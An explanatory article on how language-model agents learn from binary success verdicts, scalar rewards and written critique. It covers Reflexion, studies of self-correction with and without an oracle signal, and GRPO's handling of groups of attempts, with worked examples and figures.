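# Learning from success or failure: binary feedback, scalar rewards and written critique for language-model agents

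## What is a binary success signal, and what are the alternatives?

A binary success signal gives a finished piece of work a single score, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Developers use these signals to improve agents, which are language models that act over several steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model gets a partial view of its surroundings, updates a memory, writes out its reasoning and acts, and the result of the action starts the next round. One complete try at a task, with all its actions and observations, is called an attempt, a trajectory or a rollout.

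Simulated household chores are a simple case. In the simulator *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), an agent does chores by typing commands and reading short descriptions of what happened. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) prints a failed attempt at one of ALFWorld's six types of chore, examining an object under a lamp. The agent is told to examine the mug with the desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then finds the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands. It picks up the mug. Its reasoning text then lists the places where a lamp might be, and it goes to desk 2, which has no lamp. There it twice enters the command to switch one on. Both times the simulator replies "Nothing happens", and the attempt ends in failure.

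The binary success signal for this attempt is 0. A scalar reward is any single number that scores an attempt or a step. The binary signal is the coarsest case, and a finer one might give half a point for holding the mug. Shridhar and colleagues report a partial-credit score alongside the plain success rate. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, an agent that puts a cold one there has met one of three goal conditions and scores 0.33. The two measures can differ widely. When Shridhar and colleagues moved their trained agent from text into a visual 3D version of unfamiliar rooms, it completed none of the lamp tasks but met 15% of their goal conditions. A learner given only the binary signal would have received all zeros on those tasks. A drawback of partial credit is that it also rewards unfinished work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) acknowledges this about its own scheme, which averages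 yes-or-no judgements over a checklist of requirements.

When nobody can write a scoring rule, developers often train a reward model on examples of human or AI judgements to predict a scalar reward. The remaining alternative is written critique, which says what was wrong with an attempt or how to improve it, such as "the lamp was beside you when you picked up the mug". An agent's critique of its own attempt is called a reflection.

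### Where the verdict comes from

A verifier is the procedure that produces the success signal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function v, where v(y) = 1 if output y is correct and 0 otherwise. In the mug task, the environment provides the signal, because the simulator tracks every object and can check whether the goal state holds. Scripts can do the same for real software by checking whether a file exists or a setting has changed, but an engineer has to write a new check for each task.

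For questions with a known answer, the usual verifier checks for an exact match. Shinn and colleagues used this check on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, because grading free text reliably is a long-standing problem. Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. It is also an oracle signal, meaning that it is computed from the true answer, which the agent would not have in real use. For code, the verifier is normally a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists proof checkers, database lookups and game results as verifiers.

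Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards that a verifier issues automatically. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that this is practical because a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is not swayed by flattery, as a learned scorer can be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* names only one way for such a reward to go wrong, the false pass, in which an incorrect solution passes. That seems too generous, because exact matching also produces false fails, in which the verifier rejects a correct solution.

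Many tasks have no such program, but a second language model can read the attempt and judge whether it succeeded. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses a judge for computer-use tasks because they were too varied to write a state check for each. To test such judges, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 attempts by agents operating smartphones. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion, which suggests that success on such tasks is sometimes unclear even to people. The best judge matched the final labels on 90.9% of attempts, but this isn't comparable with the 88.4%, which measures agreement between individuals rather than with a consensus. Changing the model while keeping the same judging method shifted results by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In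 the hardest cases, one model tended to fail successful attempts and another to pass failed ones.

### Where the improvement is kept

An agent can benefit later from any kind of feedback only if something from it is kept, either in the text the agent reads before acting or in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Arunkumar and colleagues describe improvement through text as temporary, since it exists only in the prompt, and changes to the weights as permanent.

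In the mug task, a note that the lamp is on desk 1 helps on the next attempt and takes almost no effort to write, but it is useless in a different house. Changing the model's weights could teach it a habit that carries over to other houses, such as looking around before walking away. This would probably take many attempts in many rooms, and nobody could tell what the model had learned by reading the weights.

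### How much one bit can carry

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. The information in the verdict cannot exceed the uncertainty about it beforehand, which is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The average information in a verdict is found by multiplying how surprising each outcome is by how often it happens, then adding the results. When success and failure are equally likely, the average is 1 bit, the maximum. At a 10% success rate, a success carries 3.3 bits and a failure 0.15, so the average is 0.47 bits. At a 1% success rate, the average falls to 0.08 bits. It is the same at 99%, because swapping the probabilities of success and failure doesn't change the average.

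The essay *bits per sample* compares this with ordinary training on text, where the learner sees the right answer and gains −log2 p bits. A learner that gave the right answer a 1% chance gains 6.6 bits, about eighty times what the verdict carries on average. The gap grows with the amount the model writes before each verdict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model writes more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) on a hard reasoning problem before it receives its one bit, and that an agent on a long task may write a million. It also estimates that, for most of the process of training on text, each token yields about 3 bits.

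*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment consistent with this arithmetic. A model was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, and at one bit per verdict, that gives at most about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. This result would be expected if the verdicts left very little to store, although it does not confirm the exact count.

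Success bits can still be an effective way to train. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which calls itself speculative, notes that training on success or failure often produces strong gains within as few as ten updates, which training on text almost never does. It suggests that this is because most of the bits in ordinary text concern wording that doesn't matter to the task, whereas the success bit is entirely about the task. It also argues that because there are so few bits, the method works only on models that are already strong. A model that sometimes finds the lamp may need only a small correction, but one that cannot read the room description needs far more information than a series of zeros can supply.

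Dymetman shows that a binary reward also cannot distinguish between correct solutions, a limit that entropy does not capture. A model that always produces one correct answer scores the same as a model that produces many different ones. In the mug task, an agent that goes straight to desk 1 and an agent that opens all six drawers first both earn a 1.

The entropy ceiling applies only to the verdict, and the agent sees much more than that during an attempt. The room description lists 18 places to look. To a newcomer who considers them all equally likely, the sentence "the lamp is on desk 1" carries log2 18, or about 4.2 bits. The failed agent already had that information in its record of the attempt, but the score of 0 didn't identify it. *bits per sample* makes a similar observation about people: a repeat entrepreneur learns a great deal from what happened while running the last company, but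 very little from the fact that it succeeded or failed.

### The case for written critique

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure. In the failed mug attempt, opening the drawers was harmless, picking up the mug was right, and leaving desk 1 was the mistake. The verdict applies equally to all three steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, describes a software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares several attempts at a task with their average, assigns the same credit to every token in an attempt. In a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

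Shinn and colleagues' remedy is Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a reflection after a failure and reads it before trying again. They claim that verbal feedback allows more nuanced guidance, such as targeted changes to particular actions, whereas scalar rewards are "challenging to perform accurate credit assignment with". They concede that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself (or on hand-written evaluation rules) and has no formal guarantee of success. They expected it to improve as models did.

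The claim is most convincing against a single number for a whole attempt, and weaker against scalar rewards for individual steps. A process reward model scores each step separately and needs no written critique, yet Zhang considers it a method of credit assignment.

A written critique does not solve the credit assignment problem either, because whoever writes it still has to find the mistake first. Shinn and colleagues name credit assignment as the reason useful reflections are hard to generate. Their own example shows how a reflection can help without identifying the cause of a failure. After the failed mug attempt, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. Shinn and colleagues present the order of search as the lesson. But in the successful second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug first again, and then switched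 on the lamp without leaving the desk. The lamp's location was the useful part of the reflection, and the advice about order seems to have been irrelevant.

Zhang gives a more general reason for caution. A written record of attempts may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose some hidden circumstance determined which action the agent took, and every recorded attempt succeeded. The record would be equally consistent with the action raising the chance of success and with the action lowering it. To find out, one has to restore the situation and try the alternative, for example, by putting the agent back at desk 1 with the mug in its hand and having it use the lamp. A critic that only reads the log is guessing, which is easy in a bedroom with one lamp but may not be in a large codebase.

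Researchers now use language in more ways than Shinn and colleagues did. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, sorts the field by when language has its effect. Language can define the task, as the instruction about the mug does. It can guide the agent while it works, through critique, error messages or stored notes, without changing the weights. It can also shape training, and so affect everything the model does afterwards. In the survey's example of a coding agent, language has all three roles. A bug report sets the goal, error messages from the tests guide each revision, and developers later use the collected successes and failures to retrain the model.

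The survey also counts some scalar rewards as verbal feedback. Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the feedback's language they keep. At one end, the model trains on the full text of a critique together with the corrected answer. At the other, methods reduce a judgement that one response is better than another to a single scalar before updating the weights. The survey credits "richer supervision" for a well-known result in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such comparisons outperformed one more than a hundred times larger. That training used the most compressed signal in the survey's ordering, so the result is poor evidence that written critique works better than scalar rewards.

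The survey reports only partial progress on the two disadvantages that Shinn and colleagues conceded in 2023. Separately trained critics now do better than a model that reviews its own work, but self-correction still gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that made the mistake. There are still no formal guarantees, and Tayal and colleagues write that it is still unclear when verbal feedback lets an agent learn from fewer attempts.

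## How can an agent improve from a success bit without retraining?

An agent with fixed weights can still do better on its next attempt if the text it reads beforehand changes. In Reflexion, the method behind the mug-and-lamp example, Shinn and colleagues treat the agent's behaviour as the product of the model's weights and a memory written in plain language, and they update only the memory.

### The Reflexion loop

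Reflexion has three components. The actor is a language model that reads the task and the memory, then acts until the attempt ends. The evaluator, which can be an exact-match check, a hand-written rule or another language model, scores the attempt. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the attempt, the score and the existing memory, and writes a reflection. The program adds the reflection to the memory, resets the environment and runs the actor again. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt. Models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once, so Shinn and colleagues usually kept one to three reflections.

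In the mug task, the actor came closer to succeeding on its first attempt than the verdict suggests. After picking up the mug, it planned to look for a lamp at desk 1 first, which was the right place. But it was already at desk 1, so the simulator answered its command to go there with "Nothing happens", and the actor moved on to desk 2. The reflection gave the lamp's location but didn't mention this wasted command, which may well have misled the actor. With the reflection in memory, the second attempt took only three commands.

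### Results on chores, questions and shopping

Reflexion did best on ALFWorld. Shinn and colleagues tested it with GPT-3 on 134 household tasks, with two worked examples in the prompt. The simulator signals only when a task is complete, so the agent needed another way to decide when to give up on an attempt. One version used a language model to decide, and the other used a hand-written rule. Under the rule, the agent stopped and reflected if the same action had brought the same response for more than three cycles, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. With this rule, it solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 attempts. A comparison agent that restarted on the same rule but wrote no reflections stopped improving between attempts 6 and 7, and was 22 percentage points behind Reflexion after 12 attempts.

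Both agents had the rule, so it can't explain the gap. It still helped both of them, and it encodes a person's knowledge of how agents get stuck in this simulator, which a success bit doesn't provide. The total also counts a task as solved once any attempt succeeds, and every attempt at a task takes place in the same room. Shinn and colleagues attribute part of the gain to notes that let the agent search a room thoroughly over several attempts. This teaches the agent where things are in one room, and the score doesn't measure whether it would do any better in the next. Another part of the gain looks more like a correction of bad habits, since reflections removed almost all the failures in which the agent acted as though it held an object it had never picked up.

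The HotPotQA experiment came closer to learning from a single bit. The agent answered 100 questions and was told after each attempt whether its answer exactly matched the correct one. It could retry a question until it had failed three times in a row. When Shinn and colleagues supplied the relevant Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose from 60% to 77% with text-davinci-003, from 57% to 71% with GPT-3.5 and from 68% to 80% with GPT-4. When the agent had to search Wikipedia itself, accuracy with the same three models rose from 30% to 55%, from 26% to 38% and from 39% to 51%. The oldest model gained the most in both settings, although Shinn and colleagues describe self-correction as an ability that emerges in stronger models.

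They also tested whether the reflection added anything to the record of the failure. One agent reread its last attempt before trying again, and another also wrote a reflection on it. The agent that wrote a reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. This is their most direct evidence that the written reflection helps, although the difference is only 8 questions out of 100 and they give no margin of error.

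In one of their printed examples, however, the improvement seems to have come from trying again rather than from the reflection. The agent had to find which role in the comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. It looked up Gorden Kaye, who starred in the comedy but wasn't in the film, and got the question wrong. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had already done. On the second attempt it ignored this bad advice, looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and got the question right.

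Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't useful. They blame a lack of exploration. In ALFWorld, the observations show what the agent can do next, and Wikipedia searches don't have to be very precise. A shop's search engine handles ambiguous wording badly, so the agent has to try quite different queries, which its reflections didn't help it do.

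### The oracle-signal objection

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, object that results like the HotPotQA one depend on knowing the right answer. Shinn and colleagues write that reflection improved accuracy "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent does not see that answer, but the exact-match verdict it receives comes from comparing its response with it. Huang and colleagues point out that if the true answer were already known in real use, there would be little reason to ask the model.

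They tested this by having models review and revise their answers up to twice. In one condition, they checked each answer against the true one and had the model revise only the wrong ones. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests used school maths problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and the 100 HotPotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used, this time without a search tool.

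| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, revised with oracle signal | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, revised twice without it | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, revised with oracle signal | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, revised twice without it | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

With the oracle signal, every score rises. Without it, every score falls. Some arithmetic explains why. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of right answers that it breaks. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

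$$\Delta = (1-A)R - A H.$$

An oracle signal protects every right answer, which sets H to zero. The score then cannot fall, however poor the reflections are.

Accuracy can also rise a long way without any reflection. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. Suppose a program knew which of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong and guessed at random among the options not yet tried. On average, it would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, or half in total. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for the model's own revisions. On this test, knowing which answers were wrong could account for nearly all of the gain.

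The objection applies fully to Reflexion's results on HotPotQA, but less to those on ALFWorld. There, the rule that triggers a reflection uses only what the agent has seen, and an agent in a real kitchen could often tell whether the lamp was on. Huang and colleagues recommend outside feedback where it exists, such as running code against tests. Reflexion's programming agent relied instead on tests it wrote itself. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-ReST*, accepted the objection and moved reflection into training, where true answers are available. Their finished agent normally answers without reflecting.

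### Newer models revising without a verdict

The models in those experiments are now more than three years old. Tianzhu Zhang repeated the test on 29 open-weight models and three sets of questions, and got more mixed results. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. It lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, even though revising made about a fifth of its right answers wrong.

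The formula also explains why a strong model has little to gain. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems at the first try. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 errors and broke 31 of its right answers. It was thus about eleven times as likely to fix a given error as to spoil a given success, and it still finished four problems worse off. With a perfect verdict it would have kept the 27 repairs and avoided the 31 losses. (A length limit cut short the model's reasoning on 650 of the first answers, so it might behave differently with more room.)

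Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, are more optimistic. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and found that revision without outside feedback helped on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The gains were by far the most consistent on SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that a whole formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13% on reasoning and expert-knowledge questions.

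This fits the objection, because a model that can check its own SAT solution has a reliable success bit without needing one from outside. Across the subtasks of one reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues likewise found larger gains where answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65.

Their gains on harder questions are weaker evidence of self-correction. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20%, even though it abandoned 63% of its initially right answers. A model that starts with so few right answers can gain by changing its answers almost indiscriminately. Stav and colleagues also compare two or three calls to the model with a single call, and don't report how well the model would have done if it had used the same number of calls to generate fresh answers.

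Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, already do some reviewing unprompted. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), this reviewing mostly confirms the candidate answer they have already reached. The gains from training did not come from learning to correct mistakes.

### Does reflection beat simply trying again?

Suppose that a reliable verdict is available. A reflection still has to be better than a plain retry, in which the agent starts afresh with no memory of the failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

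$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt at any task would solve 88% of tasks within six attempts without learning anything. In practice the share is lower, because some tasks are beyond the agent's ability however often it tries.

Shinn and colleagues found that agents that simply retried on HotPotQA never solved a question they had failed the first time, even with some randomness in their answers. In later experiments, plain retry did help. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), an agent that merely retried exam questions improved significantly with every model, perhaps because it picked its second most likely answer. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight models had to invent new trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test whether people think before they answer. Pass rates rose by about 22 points on a second try. Having the model explain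 its error gave the largest average gain, but a plain retry did about as well as two other kinds of reflection. Models trained to reason had no advantage.

Reflection compares less well once cost is counted, since each reflection takes extra calls to the model and lengthens the next prompt. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave several methods the same dollar budget and let each retry the problems it had not solved. Ordinary step-by-step prompting beat Reflexion on arithmetic puzzles, programming and HotPotQA, although they expect Reflexion to pull ahead on programming with a larger budget. More randomness in the answers also raised the success rate on the puzzles, which suggests that much of the benefit of retrying came from variety between attempts. They concede that their method needs a verifier too, which a real user wouldn't have on HotPotQA.

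The most careful comparison is in *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which retested ALFWorld and HotPotQA with GPT-4o-mini. Every version of the agent was given the same first attempt, so only the retries could differ. After six attempts at the 134 ALFWorld tasks, the agent had solved 76.1% with reflections and 74.6% without them. After five attempts at 100 HotPotQA questions, the scores were 49% with reflections and 50% without. The agent without reflections had fixed 14 of the 64 questions it first failed, whereas Shinn and colleagues had seen none fixed. Reflexion's large lead of 2023 did not reappear, though different models and prompts may explain some of the change.

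The reflections made the agent much less likely to repeat a failed sequence of actions exactly, and no exact repeat ever succeeded. On ALFWorld, about 38% of retries without reflections were exact repeats, compared with 11% with them. But four out of five changed attempts also failed. The agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. If a reflection identifies the wrong step as the mistake, the agent can stick to a bad plan that it would have escaped by starting fresh. Showing the agent its reflections before only about three in four retries produced the best final score, 81.3%, though with 134 tasks the lead over always showing them could be chance.

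Bai and colleagues then tested three newer models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks such as filling in forms. Each agent had six attempts. The table also includes their own method, VEX², in which a model lists competing plans after each failure and divides the remaining attempts among them.

| Tasks solved within six attempts (%) | Plain retry | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|
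| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

Reflexion beat plain retry with two models and did worse with the third. Its 16-point gain on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano is far larger than chance would explain, so its 2023 failure was not a permanent limit of the method. Two newer note-keeping methods also gave inconsistent results.

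VEX² was the only method to come out ahead in all six settings, although its lead with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. In one case, the agent chose the requested shade of foundation but bought the wrong product. VEX² kept the shade and allotted three of the five remaining attempts to other products, two to rechecking the options on the same page, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. This supports the original diagnosis that Reflexion explored too little on WebShop.

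These results may not carry over to the strongest models, because the three models tested are lightweight. Bai and colleagues equalised the number of attempts but not the amount of text the models wrote, which favours the methods that write notes. WebShop also awards partial credit, and one printed record includes a score of 0.67 for a wrong purchase, so the notes written for that task may have drawn on more than a success bit.

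### Would bare numbers do as well as words?

If written reflections often add little to a retry, the agent may not need them. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put only past answers and their scores into the prompt, with no written critique. After each answer, the program adds the full text and a number labelled "Reward", then asks for another. In the main version, it alternates between asking for something completely different and for an improvement on what has scored well. Song and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning, because the model's answers improve with reward while its weights stay the same.

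The first test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model, GPT-4.1, scored each step of its own solutions according to whether 24 could still be reached. After 50 attempts it had solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 44% for Reflexion and 49% for independent attempts. However, the independent attempts look like a weak baseline, because Potamitis and Arora reached 94% by retrying with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, though perhaps with more attempts.

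ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, gives points whenever the agent reaches a subgoal. With GPT-4.1 mini, the best attempts averaged 88 points out of 100 when the agent saw its past rewards, and 74 with Reflexion. Reflexion wasn't short of information, because Song and colleagues had let it see the rewards of the latest attempt before it wrote its reflection. On one set of competition maths problems, however, a reasoning model did slightly better when it critiqued and rewrote its own answers than when it saw its past rewards, and the smaller model Phi-4 scored the same with past rewards as with Reflexion.

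The most revealing test asked GPT-4.1 mini to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers appeared after the model's training ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, and Reflexion scored 0.46. With rewards in the prompt, the score kept rising over 200 rounds and reached 0.59. The model must have been learning something from the rewards, since it had no other way to recover the missing text. But this is again an oracle signal, and an informative one, because the score changes whenever a few more words match.

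These experiments are strong evidence that an agent can learn from scalar rewards without written critique, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from a success bit. The Game of 24 agent received four scores per attempt, and the ScienceWorld agent earned points along the way. If the abstract task had returned 1 for a perfect match and 0 for anything else, the model would have received 200 zeros.

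The same problem arises in any loop that stops at the first success, as Reflexion does. Every attempt in the agent's memory is then a failure, so every stored reward is 0. Song and colleagues in effect tested this case when they replaced all the rewards with zeros, and performance dropped. The agent knows what to avoid, but it cannot tell from the rewards which failure came closest to success. It has to work that out from the record of what happened, and Reflexion uses the self-reflection model for this.

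## How does a success bit change a model's weights, and when does it teach nothing?

Changing a model's weights doesn't require a written account of what went wrong. It only requires a rule for making some attempts more likely and others less likely. The standard rule is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model itself, viewed as a set of probabilities for what to write next. The model makes an attempt, the verifier scores it, and the training program shifts the weights slightly. On average, the shift is

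$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the success rate, and π_θ(y) for the probability that the model produces attempt y. The gradient of log π_θ(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. The advantage A(y) sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. The log-probability of an attempt is a sum with one term for each token the model wrote, so the same advantage multiplies every token's term.

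In the simplest version, the advantage equals the reward, so a failed attempt, with a reward of 0, adds nothing to the weight update. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, proved for a simplified planning problem that training this way is equivalent to supervised training on the model's own correct attempts. In their analysis, it outperforms training on a fixed set of solutions because the model keeps making new attempts as it improves, and some of these are correct solutions that the fixed set lacked.

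### How GRPO compares attempts

Ignoring failures wastes most of the model's experience on hard tasks. Developers therefore usually subtract a baseline from each reward, so that an attempt changes the weights only if its reward is higher or lower than expected. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of attempts.

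Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the mug task and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. GRPO applies 0.75 to every token the model wrote in a successful attempt, including any commands that needlessly opened drawers. It applies −0.25 to every token in a failed attempt, even if the model correctly issued the command to pick up the mug.

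Comparing the attempts assigns some credit to individual actions. If all eight attempts began by opening the same drawer, that action gets two pushes of 0.75 and six of −0.25, which cancel. If only failed attempts went to desk 2 with the mug, that action gets only negative pushes. A single group can still mislead, since both successes might happen to share a pointless step. Such coincidences average out only over many groups, which is why some methods try to give each step its own credit.

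The usual version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, as *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) describes. In the mug example, the standard deviation is 0.43, which turns 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. The division gives the most weight to rare outcomes. In a group of eight attempts, a lone success gets 2.65, while each of seven successes gets 0.38.

When every token gets the same advantage and the program adds up each token's contribution to the update, a long correct attempt changes the weights more than a short one. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used this effect deliberately to teach a trillion-parameter model to reason at length. The reasoning became so long and repetitive that they later divided each attempt's total by its number of tokens.

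### Groups that teach nothing

If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group has used up computing time and taught the model nothing. With N independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, this happens with probability

$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that every attempt fails.

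| Success rate | No signal from 8 attempts | From 16 attempts | From 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | effectively 0% |

The model learns as little at a 99% success rate as at a 1% rate, just as a single verdict carries equally little information at both. Larger groups of attempts help, but at a 1% success rate the model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

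Long tasks easily fall into the uninformative range. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes a 10-step task in about 11% of attempts and a 20-step task in about 1%. Going from 10 steps to 20 raises the share of groups of eight attempts that give no training signal from about 40% to 91%, even though the agent is equally good at each step.

In practice, more attempts are wasted than a model's average success rate would suggest. In *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, a Stanford student project, Yao (2026) tested a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had already trained on 1,000 worked solutions and solved 8.6% of puzzles on the first try. If every puzzle had been equally hard for it, 49% of groups of eight attempts would have failed completely, but 59% did because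 the successes were concentrated on the easier puzzles. After 60 updates with a close relative of GRPO, the model's first-try success rate had barely changed, at 8.8%.

One remedy is to choose tasks that the model sometimes solves, but the choice has to change as the model learns. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems 20 times over. The share of problems that it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later attempts were at problems from which it had little left to learn. Tang and colleagues switched to harder problems partway through training. Selecting tasks also takes extra compute, because the model has to attempt a task before the program can determine whether it is too easy or too hard.

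Selection can't help if the model fails at every available task. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) reports this problem with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The tasks were naming the colour made by mixing two others, giving a word's opposite, sorting words into categories, copying text and turning a positive sentence into a negative one. One version of the model received a reward of 1 for passing a strict check and 0 otherwise. After 100,000 attempts at each task, its average reward was still at or near zero, apart from brief spikes.

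The other version earned a graded reward based on how close its output was in meaning to an answer from GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. This closeness was computed by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The reward rose on all five tasks, to between 0.7 and 0.8 for opposites and about 0.4 for reversed sentences.

These curves show that the graded reward gave the model something to learn from, but not how many more correct answers the model produced, because Plashchinsky scored each version only on its own reward. A sentence can be close in meaning to the reference and still be wrong, and on the sentence task the model settled into an almost fixed way of rewriting. Training first on a few correct examples, as Yao did, might also have let the model learn from the binary reward.

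### Which correct answers does the model learn?

Even when the verdicts vary, they don't determine which correct answers the model will give after training. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, of which only A, B and C are correct. The base model (the model before this training) produces a correct output half the time. The table compares it with four models that training might produce.

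| Probability (%) | A | B | C | D (wrong) | E (wrong) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 22 | 18 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Base model restricted to correct answers | 20 | 44 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Only A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balanced, with some errors | 18.6 | 40.9 | 33.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 93 |
| Mostly C | 5 | 5 | 88 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

The second and third rows both have an expected reward of 1, as does any other mixture of A, B and C. Of these two rows, only the second keeps the base model's variety.

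A common addition to the reward favours the second row. Developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities q have moved from the base model's probabilities a:

$$J_\beta(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[v(y)] - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{a(y)}.$$

Here v(y) is the verdict and β sets the strength of the penalty. Restricting the base model to correct answers doubles the probability of each one, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. Always answering A makes A ten times as likely, which gives log 10, or 2.30. The restricted model therefore scores higher for any positive β. Dymetman shows that the restricted model has the smallest divergence of any distribution that is always correct, and that the highest-scoring distribution approaches it as β shrinks towards zero.

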